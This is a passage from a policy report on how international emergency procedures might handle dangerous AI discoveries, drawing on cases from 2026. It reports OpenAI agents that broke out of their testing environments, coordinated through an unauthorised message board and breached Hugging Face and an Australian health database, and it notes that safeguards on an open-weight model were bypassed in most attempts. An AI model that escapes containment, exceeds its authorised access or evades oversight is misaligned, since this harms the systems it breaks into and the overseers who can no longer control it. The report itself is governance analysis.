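- 7 October: members supported finishing the release "as soon as possible" and giving priority to diesel, which was scarce, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026).
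- 15 October: 218 days after the decision, members had released about 330 million barrels. The Governing Board agreed to complete the rest promptly, "in line with national circumstances", according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

Some members had released more than they had pledged, and the agency expected the final total to exceed 400 million barrels. The slower pace in July was partly a reaction to better crude supplies in Asia, not just a failure to deliver. No member had missed a deadline, because the agreement let each one choose its own timing.

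### Trade rulings

A reversed default became routine at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its predecessor, an agreement called the GATT, settled disputes through panels of experts, but member states adopted a panel's report only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. In 1993 and 1994, for example, panels found that European rules on banana imports broke the agreement, and the members never adopted either report.

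From 1995 the WTO adopted each ruling unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. This "reverse consensus" also applied to setting up a panel and to authorising the winner to retaliate if the loser did not comply. Members have never rejected a ruling this way. When the United States and four Latin American countries brought a new case about bananas, the WTO adopted the rulings against the European Communities in September 1997. Europe took until 2012 to settle the dispute formally, so automatic adoption did not bring quick compliance.

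The parties could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven members serving four-year terms, three of whom heard each case. The drafters kept the ordinary default of consensus for filling vacancies, so one government could block an appointment. The United States argued that the Appellate Body was missing its deadlines and inventing obligations that governments had never accepted. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal.

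The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports. A proposal to start filling the vacancies had the support of 130 WTO members, but by early 2025 the United States had blocked it more than 80 times. The European Union, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

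The American complaint about judicial overreach had some support elsewhere, and reverse consensus made it harder to deal with. A government that thought a ruling was badly wrong could block it under the GATT but not under the WTO, where blocking appointments to the Appellate Body was the strongest means of pressure it had left.

### When states accept a reversed default

Each of these arrangements was narrow. The Council members that voted for snapback in 2015 knew exactly which sanctions would return, because the Council had already adopted them. The IEA's treaty fixes the percentages and the sharing formula. Each WTO ruling covers one dispute and applies rules that governments have already accepted. Governments would have been much less likely to let an unspecified response begin automatically.

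Members also expected to benefit from these rules. Any oil importer might be the target of the next embargo, and a country that loses one trade case may win another. Russia and China wanted the sanctions on Iran lifted, and in exchange they gave up their veto over restoring them. All three groups of states agreed to their rules before they knew when anyone would invoke them. A government that already expects to lose from a particular emergency has little reason to give up its veto.

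Even then, a veto often survived at another step:

| Arrangement | What happens by default | What can stop it | Where one actor could still block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | Old sanctions return after 30 days | A Council resolution, open to veto | Enforcement by each state |
| Exports to Iran | The Council approves a sale after five working days | A Council resolution, open to veto | The participants' earlier recommendation |
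| IEA oil sharing | Cuts and sharing begin | A special majority | Delivery, if a government refuses to comply |
| WTO rulings | Members adopt the ruling | A consensus against it | Appointments to the Appellate Body |

Good drafting can close some of these gaps. The IEA's treaty allows members to go ahead when the secretariat does not make a finding. Judges of the International Court of Justice stay in office until the UN fills their places, and a similar rule could have kept the WTO's Appellate Body working if its members had been willing to stay. Enforcement is harder to protect because it usually takes place on a state's own territory and through its own officials. A reversed default can produce a decision against that state's wishes, but other states then need a way to act without its help, such as closing their airspace to an aircraft or their markets to a product.

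## Three AI alarms of 2026 and the channels they used

Governments have no treaty on how to respond to the discovery of a dangerous AI capability, so companies and officials improvised three times in 2026. Each time, they were responding to findings about AI models breaking into computer systems or weakening encryption.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an American frontier developer, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working attacks that used them. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning.

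Anthropic held back the model's public release and gave access to about 40 organisations that build or run critical software, so they could repair flaws in it before attackers had similar models. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, and fewer than 1% had been repaired. No one had been harmed, but the flaws were in software that people use in every country.

Anthropic knew first, and the US government knew before the public. The company said it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials before the announcement. It is not clear when those talks began, although a rule with a reporting deadline would depend on that date. The public part of the response went as follows:

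- 7 April, day 0. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of several of the largest American banks at the Treasury.
- 10 April, day 3. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks and financial firms. The Bank of England was planning a meeting with bank and insurance executives.
- 16 April, day 9. Finance officials from around the world were discussing the model in Washington, at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.
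- 18 May, day 41. The press reported that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, through which the central banks, finance ministries and regulators of the main economies coordinate.
- 6 July, day 90. This was Anthropic's own deadline for a public report on what it had learned and which flaws had been fixed.

The Treasury meeting came together quickly partly by luck. Many of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for an industry group's meeting, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Bank regulators also had an advantage over most other regulators because they supervise a few very large firms and already require them to hold capital against cyberattacks. Hospitals and water companies run the same operating systems, but no official could have called the heads of most of them into one room.

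The officials wanted the banks to know about the risk and take precautions. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 10 April that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic presented the delay as its own decision, and both accounts may be true. At the time, the company was in court with the Pentagon over a decision to label it a supply-chain risk. That dispute did not stop the talks about Mythos, but the talks depended on Anthropic's willingness to take part.

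The Canadian and British central banks acted after the announcement, probably because of it. Other governments seem to have had no better source than the press. Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that the officials in Washington had far more questions than answers. The Financial Stability Board was a natural place to take those questions, but it can only make recommendations, and its members come mostly from large economies. Even the plan to brief it did not become public until almost six weeks after the announcement.

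### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of their testing environments.

People learned of the breach in stages:

- July. Hugging Face and the public learned of the attack, at the latest by the 29th.
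- 29 July. OpenAI had by then said that the agent had also breached other services, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*.
- September. The UN's scientific panel on AI published an account of the attack as the General Assembly opened, about two months after it happened.
- 23 September. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

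Australia learned of the intrusion only months after it happened, according to a headline in The News International, which also covered the Security Council's debate in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It is unclear whether the Australian database was one of the "other services" of July. If it was, the Australian public heard of it at least 56 days after OpenAI acknowledged that there were more victims.

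A government was therefore among the last to learn of an intrusion into its own system. The Early Notification Convention would have required a warning after a comparable nuclear accident, but no treaty required the United States to pass on what an American company knew.

### The cryptography findings

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers written by an internal Claude model on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the newest encryption standards. One describes a faster way for a future quantum computer to solve some of these problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

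The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptography experts, assessed the papers almost at once. It found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards, but it expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to the new encryption. The assessment is dated November and the papers came out on the last day of that month, so the panel had probably seen the results before the public did.

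On 3 December, three days after publication, the US standards agency NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Organisations in many countries use those standards, so the statement was useful far beyond the United States. Intergovernmental bodies played no visible part.

In the same week, American officials urged organisations to replace their current encryption sooner because of other, unpublished discoveries. They said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that these discoveries were unrelated to Anthropic's papers, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record (*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*, 2026).

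The two warnings were easy to confuse because officials were reassuring people about the new encryption while telling them to hurry away from the old. The warnings also came with very different public evidence. Any competent cryptographer can read Anthropic's proofs, but people who act on the second warning have to trust the American and British governments. Secrecy may well be right in that case, since publishing the details could help attackers before anyone has switched. But it also means that governments that haven't been told the details cannot judge how much time they have.

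Anthropic could take its findings to experts because they can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. In April, only those Anthropic had given access could test Mythos.

### Reporting laws in Europe and California

When Anthropic announced Mythos, two laws already required frontier developers to report some incidents. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026.

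Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines for these reports, measured in days.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models "with systemic risk", presumed for models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
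| To whom | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Theft of a model or loss of control over it that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a much greater catastrophic risk |
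| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

California's 24-hour report goes to an authority that can respond, such as the police, and not necessarily to the Office of Emergency Services. The law covers a model's deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

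Under these rules, OpenAI would have had five days to report the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office if the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. It is less certain that California's law would have required a report. Nobody was injured, so the requirement would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. Mythos had caused no incident in April, so neither law's duty to report incidents covered it.

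Both systems also collect some information before anything goes wrong. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached, or will reach, the EU's computing threshold. Companies that sign the code also send the AI Office a report on each such model's risks, normally by the time they release it in the EU. In California, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. These summaries are the closest either law comes to requiring developers to report the discovery of a dangerous capability, but a discovery made just after one summary might go unreported until the next, three months later.

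Neither law was written to warn other countries. California may share incident reports with the federal government, the governor, the legislature and other state agencies, and it exempts the reports from its public records law. The AI Office deals with the EU's member states. A government in Asia or Africa would hear of a report only if European or American officials chose to share it.

### The safety institutes and the UN panel

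Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test AI models and develop ways of measuring their capabilities. Ten of these bodies formed an international network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In late 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

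The network's members compare methods and run joint tests. They have staff who could understand a technical warning within hours, which foreign ministries mostly lack. However, no rule requires members to tell each other about a dangerous model. The institutes also rely largely on voluntary agreements for access to models before release, and a company may set conditions on who else sees the results.

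The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly approved the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is one of its chairs. The panel reviews evidence and publishes reports but does not recommend particular policies, and it can't require a company to hand over data.

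The panel's brief on the OpenAI agents gave every government, including those with no institute of their own, the same account of the July attack. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A brief after two months is quick for a UN body and useful for learning lessons, but much too slow for a warning.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

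Britain convened the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting France called for 23 September 2026 was the first to deal specifically with the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. It was a briefing, with no text under negotiation.

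By then AI had become a general concern at the UN. The Center on International Cooperation noted that 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it in that year's General Debate, up from five delegations four years earlier.

Bengio and the heads of three companies briefed the Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. All four asked for some form of incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

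- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism.
- Altman wanted fast and accurate reports, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share threats.
- Amodei wanted a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, common standards for testing, and ways for states to verify what models can do.
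- Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to share the full records of what their agents did.

The companies' requests deserve some scepticism. Altman and Amodei said they would slow down if they saw a threat, but both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Still, their requests were specific, and a reporting duty would bind them as well as their competitors.

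The United States opposed any new international controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that concern about AI did not justify pausing its development or restricting it through new global structures, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Anadolu's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported that he also argued that the United States was already taking steps to develop the technology safely, and that each country should build its own capacity to understand and use it. He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits.

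Kratsios had given another reason at a summit in New Delhi in February, where he said AI could not lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). President Trump emphasised competition, telling the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead.

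The American case is stronger than its critics usually allow. The amendments to the health regulations took effect more than five years after the COVID-19 emergency began, and a comparable AI treaty could be obsolete before it took effect. National officials also handled Mythos faster than any global body would have. But the argument is weaker for a country such as Australia, whose officials could not have known what an American company's agent had done.

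China favoured international governance. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI a shared asset for all humanity and said companies should submit to public regulation and oversight. He also criticised unnamed major powers for seeking "digital hegemony" and forcing other countries to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says China does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework.

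That position suits China's interests, as the American one suits Washington's. Chinese companies lead in openly available models, and UN rules would constrain the American companies that are ahead. Beijing also wants to keep some of its technology at home. By November two Chinese ministries had proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the country's export controls, partly to keep AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*.

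Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that AI companies were right to say that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He said that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency and seek a single set of global standards. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also called for more transparency from AI companies and better protection against accidents. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

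France, which chaired the meeting, went furthest and called for a global mechanism to govern AI. Russia's representative agreed that humans should control AI but said that each state should set its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. In practice this put Russia closer to the United States than to France. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned the Council not to wait for a collapse before organising collective defences. A permanent member could veto any resolution to organise them.

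### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China, which had disagreed most sharply in the Council, agreed on an AI incident alert system between themselves three days later. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September and kept the dispute over American chip exports out of the talks. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and both sides announced the agreement on 26 September.

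China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). In the same talks, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ChinaTechNews' *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reported that the White House called the wider talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

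The two sides agreed quickly because they settled very little. Neither had to stop developing a model, admit inspectors or accept a vote by other countries, so the channel did not conflict with what Kratsios had told the Council. During the same summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. The two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were to take the dialogue further when they met in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

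A direct line between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier developers, since nearly all of them are American or Chinese. It would not by itself help the other 190 or so governments. A warning about an American agent in an Australian database, for example, would have gone to China rather than Australia. The channel also depends on each government knowing what its own companies have found.

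By 17 November, 52 days after the agreement and the day before the summit opened, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would trigger an alert or what either government would do after receiving one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

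## Testing each design on a dangerous AI discovery

States could copy for AI any of the emergency procedures of the WHO, the IAEA, ICAO and the Security Council. Running one imaginary case through each gives a rough idea of how far the case would get and who could block it.

### The scenario

On day 0, a company's tests show that its unreleased model can find flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, far faster than defenders can repair the flaws. The model's weights, the trained numbers needed to run it, are on the company's servers. Nobody has been harmed. The company tells its government on day 1, and the government passes on the facts when a rule obliges it to. The company is American or Chinese, like nearly all frontier developers, so its home government has a veto in the Security Council.

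OpenAI reached a similar point on the night of 6 August 2026. After a few days of testing an upcoming model called Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability under its own safety rules. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). *OpenAI Pauses Astra AI Model Over Autonomous Cyberattack Risks* (2026), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents, records that the company paused development while it tightened its controls.

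AI can already turn a published security fix into a working attack before the fix reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users of its Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and Firefox ships updates weekly. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them.

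### How soon others would catch up

The first rival could arrive within weeks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had measured. Both are closed models, which run only on their developers' servers.

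Open-weight models take longer to catch up. AISI found that two recent ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

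Mythos Preview provides a direct measurement of how quickly such capabilities spread. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Anyone could download the weights by the end of August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the Firefox experiments support their finding.

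Some evidence points to a longer lag. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, scored 32.2% on a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private figure may be the better guide to general ability.

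These lags are measured from one release to the next, and the scenario starts before release, so rivals might need a little longer. Even so, a second company may have a similar model by day 40, and anyone may be able to download one by day 180. A useful procedure would therefore hold back the first model and start repairs within days, reach other companies by about day 40, and have the worst flaws fixed by day 180.

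### Rules for the comparison

This test assumes that states had set up an AI version of each design before day 0, with the same voting rules, deadlines and powers as the original. States have not done this. If they started on day 0 and matched the pace of the 1986 nuclear conventions, the quickest precedent, they would have a notification treaty in force on day 184.

The counts exclude two veto points because they apply to every design. The company can withhold its results, and the home government can refuse to enforce a decision about servers on its own territory.

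### An executive who declares

Under the WHO's design, only the head of the organisation has to agree. In May 2026, Tedros declared an Ebola emergency two days after a laboratory identified the virus, and issued recommendations five days later. The company's test results correspond to the laboratory's identification of the virus, so at the same pace the head of an AI body would declare an emergency two days after the results and advise governments five days after that.

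The home government can block a declaration by withholding the facts, and the executive can block one by declining to declare, as Margaret Chan did for months in 2014. If the home government objects openly, it delays the declaration only by 48 hours plus the time a committee needs to meet.

By day 40, governments would have had a month of non-binding advice to keep the model off the market and speed up repairs to critical systems. By day 180, the advice would be in its second three-month term, but it could not force any company to hold back a model.

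The advice to repair software would probably work better than the WHO's travel advice. Governments ignore travel advice because they want more protection than the WHO recommends, whereas repairing software would protect them. A water company can also install an update without an order from abroad.

### A duty on states to notify

Under the IAEA's design, the home government alone decides whether to send a warning, so there is one veto point, which would probably be enough to stop the process. The Early Notification Convention covers only actual or likely releases, so a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that a model on a guarded server had not escaped and was not likely to.

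The shortest interval for this design predates the convention. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident more than 67 hours after it happened, and only after Swedish instruments had detected it. Neighbouring countries would have nothing to measure if the danger came from an unreleased AI model.

A government that wanted to warn others could send a notice by day 2. By day 40 it would have added details, and other governments could have passed the warning to their banks and hospitals. The convention would not restrict the model, or a rival's model, on day 40 or day 180.

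### A council that bans a use

ICAO's Council can amend the Technical Instructions with 21 of its 40 votes, so no single member can vote down a ban. The company's home government could block one only by withholding the test results that the Council's expert advisers would need.

The ban on battery cargo, the fastest case in this report, took 154 days from the end of the experts' meeting to its entry into force. At that speed, the AI experts would have to finish their meeting by day 26 for a ban to be in force by day 180. Nothing would have happened by day 2, and by day 40 the experts would at best have sent a recommendation to the body above them. The new limits on power banks came about 14 months after the fire, and on that timetable there would be no ban by day 180.

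The ban would cover a use, such as giving the public access to any model above a certain level of hacking ability. Its one great advantage is that it would therefore bind every company at once, including those that had not yet caught up. But it would come at about the time people could download an equivalent model.

### One authority whose order others copy

The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 Boeing aircraft in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of one of them, without needing any other country's agreement. For AI, only the home authority could order the company to keep the model on its servers, so it would be the only body able to block that response.

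The United States came close to this design in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including access by foreigners, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By the next day Anthropic had shut off two models for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to its statement in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, DW reported.

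An order could therefore hold back the model in the scenario by day 2. But an airworthiness directive names a type of aircraft, and a rival company's model would be a different type, so by day 40 the rival's government would have to issue another order. Foreign authorities could copy the first order, but only to keep the model off their own markets, where it was not yet on sale. By day 180 the first order would still bind the first company, even though anyone could download a model at least as dangerous.

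### The Security Council

A Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members. In the scenario, the home government is a permanent member and also controls the facts, so it can block a resolution either by vetoing it or by withholding information.

The Security Council passed its resolution on Ebola 41 days after the WHO declared an emergency, and its resolution on COVID-19 100 days after the UN Secretary-General appealed for a ceasefire. After a dangerous AI discovery, the Council might meet by day 2 and would have a draft at best by day 40. By day 180, it would have either made a general call for cooperation or been blocked by a veto. No permanent member expected to take the blame for Ebola, but in this case one would be home to the company and would probably regard the model as a national asset. The United States has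 also told the Council that it opposes new international controls on AI.

### A rule that takes effect unless members stop it

Under snapback, UN sanctions on Iran returned 30 days after a notification, without the consent of Russia or China. The oil-sharing treaty allows up to 23 days from a finding to action, but members have never used that procedure. Under either design, the home government could block action only by withholding the facts, since someone has to know of the danger to trigger the rule.

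On these timetables, a notification could go out by day 2, and measures would be in force by day 40 and still in force on day 180. No other design would bind several countries so early.

Snapback would put nothing into force if it were applied unchanged to AI, because it restored sanctions that the Security Council had adopted years before, and no AI measures exist to restore. The oil treaty is triggered by a number, the loss of 7% of normal supply. Tests of hacking ability also produce numbers. In one AISI test, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the network has no active defenders, so a model's score is a much weaker measure of the likely harm than a count of lost barrels.

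### The results

| Design | Who must agree | Veto points | Fastest real interval | By day 2 | By day 40 | By day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who declares | The executive | 2 | 2 days, from identifying a virus to declaring | Emergency declared | Non-binding advice in place | Advice renewed once |
| Duty to notify | The home government | 1 | Over 67 hours, before the treaty existed | A warning, if the home government chooses | Details sent, no limits on any model | The same |
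| Council ban | 21 of 40 members | 1 | 154 days, from experts' meeting to ban | Nothing | Experts' recommendation at best | At best, a ban on all companies |
| One authority's order | The home authority | 1 | 1 day, from accident to grounding | Model held back | Rival's model needs another order | First model still held back |
| Security Council | Nine of 15, with no veto | 6 | 41 days, from WHO declaration to resolution | A meeting at best | A draft at best | A general resolution or a veto |
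| Reversed default | Nobody, once a state triggers it | 1 | 30 days, from notification to sanctions | Notification sent | Measures in force, if any existed | The same |

The number of veto points does not reliably predict how a design would perform. Four of the designs have only one, but it belongs to the home government, which has the strongest reason to use it. The design in which an executive declares an emergency has two, yet it would probably lead to action sooner than the council ban, which has one.

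### If the home government wants secrecy

The home government might keep the discovery quiet because it wants to use the model itself or fears that a warning would alert attackers. The notification duty would then fail, the executive and the council of experts would have no information to act on, and no other state would know enough to trigger a reversed default.

An order to the company would still work, and it could be secret too. The US government did not publish its June order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Outsiders learned of it because Anthropic announced it and customers lost access. The model in the scenario is unreleased and has no customers, so nobody outside would notice. The order would protect against one company's model, but foreign software firms and hospitals would not know to hurry.

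A company can also tell only some governments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Briefing Governments on Cybersecurity Capabilities* reported that in April 2026 OpenAI was beginning to brief the "Five Eyes", the intelligence alliance of the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The home government could forbid such briefings. If it did not, its allies would be warned long before anyone in Africa or Latin America, and could also choose to keep the secret.

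### If an outsider makes the discovery

A tester hired by the company, or a government institute with early access, might find the danger before the company did. This would favor designs that accept information from anyone. The WHO may consider reports from outside sources, and an AI executive with the same power could start from a tester's report on day 0. Under the oil treaty, any member can ask for a finding. A foreign regulator could also act on the evidence alone, as most foreign regulators did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

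The nuclear convention is no help here, because it does not ask a neighbour with evidence to report it.

Outsiders may not be free to speak, however, because a company can make confidentiality a condition of access to an unreleased model. The tester could then tell only the company, which would again control whether anyone else learned of the discovery.

It is much easier to report a single software flaw than a general ability to find thousands of them. Ament and colleagues found that the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also depended on an unpublished flaw. They told Mozilla, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. This works when the software has an owner who can repair it. Nobody has that role for a general ability to find flaws, so a tester who discovers one has no obvious place to send the report.

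### If the weights are already public

Once anyone can download the model, no order can stop it from spreading. According to AISI, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, withdraw the model or improve its safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Price is not much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a leading closed model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

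The national order and the council ban are therefore much less useful. They could still stop cloud companies from offering the model, but this would inconvenience only careless attackers, not determined ones. The last chance to hold back GLM-5.3 by order was during the two-week delay before Z.ai published the weights, and only China's government could have given that order.

Neither host government seems ready to use that moment. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking ability of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). In China, analysts thought in July that tighter rules on open-weight models might be close (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Such rules would conflict with a strategy that has made Chinese models popular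 abroad.

Checking the facts, however, becomes easy. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, without needing anything from China. Because everyone has the model, the home government can no longer withhold evidence about it under the executive's design, the council ban, the Security Council or the reversed default. It could still refuse to send a warning under the duty to notify, but other governments could find out without one. A declaration would still come on day 2, with better evidence behind it. Openness also helps defenders, who can run the model on their own systems. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

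### How AI differs from disease, reactors and aircraft

Each design grew up around a particular kind of danger, and a dangerous model is different in ways that affect the verdicts.

| | Disease | Reactor | Aircraft | AI model before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows first | Doctors and laboratories | The plant's operator | The airline or crash investigators | The developer |
| What outsiders can detect | Infected travellers | Fallout | Wreckage and tracking data | Almost nothing |
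| What publicity does | Helps doctors find cases, but prompts travel bans | Lets people take shelter | Lets other authorities act | Warns defenders, and may help attackers |
| What other states can keep out | Some infected travellers | Very little | The aircraft | The product, but not attacks made with it |
| What a government can withdraw | Nothing | An operating licence | An airworthiness certificate | Usually nothing |

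Like AI developers, Boeing held facts that regulators needed, in its case the files for deciding whether the 737 MAX repair worked. But the FAA had certified that aircraft and could demand records from the manufacturer. AI developers still mostly decide for themselves what to test for and what to do with the results. Anthropic once promised to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened the wording in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). This freedom weakens the executive, the council and the reversed default more than the national order, because a home government can summon the company's managers and an international body cannot.

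International inspectors are unlikely to fill the gap. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

The absence of harm has its largest effect on the burden of proof. Nearly all the fast decisions in health and aviation followed deaths, a fire or a hole in an aircraft. European regulators grounded the 737 MAX because they could not rule out that its two crashes had a common cause, while the FAA waited for evidence that they did. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra would justify an order on day 0 under the European standard, but under the FAA's it would probably not justify any action until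 someone used the model in an attack.

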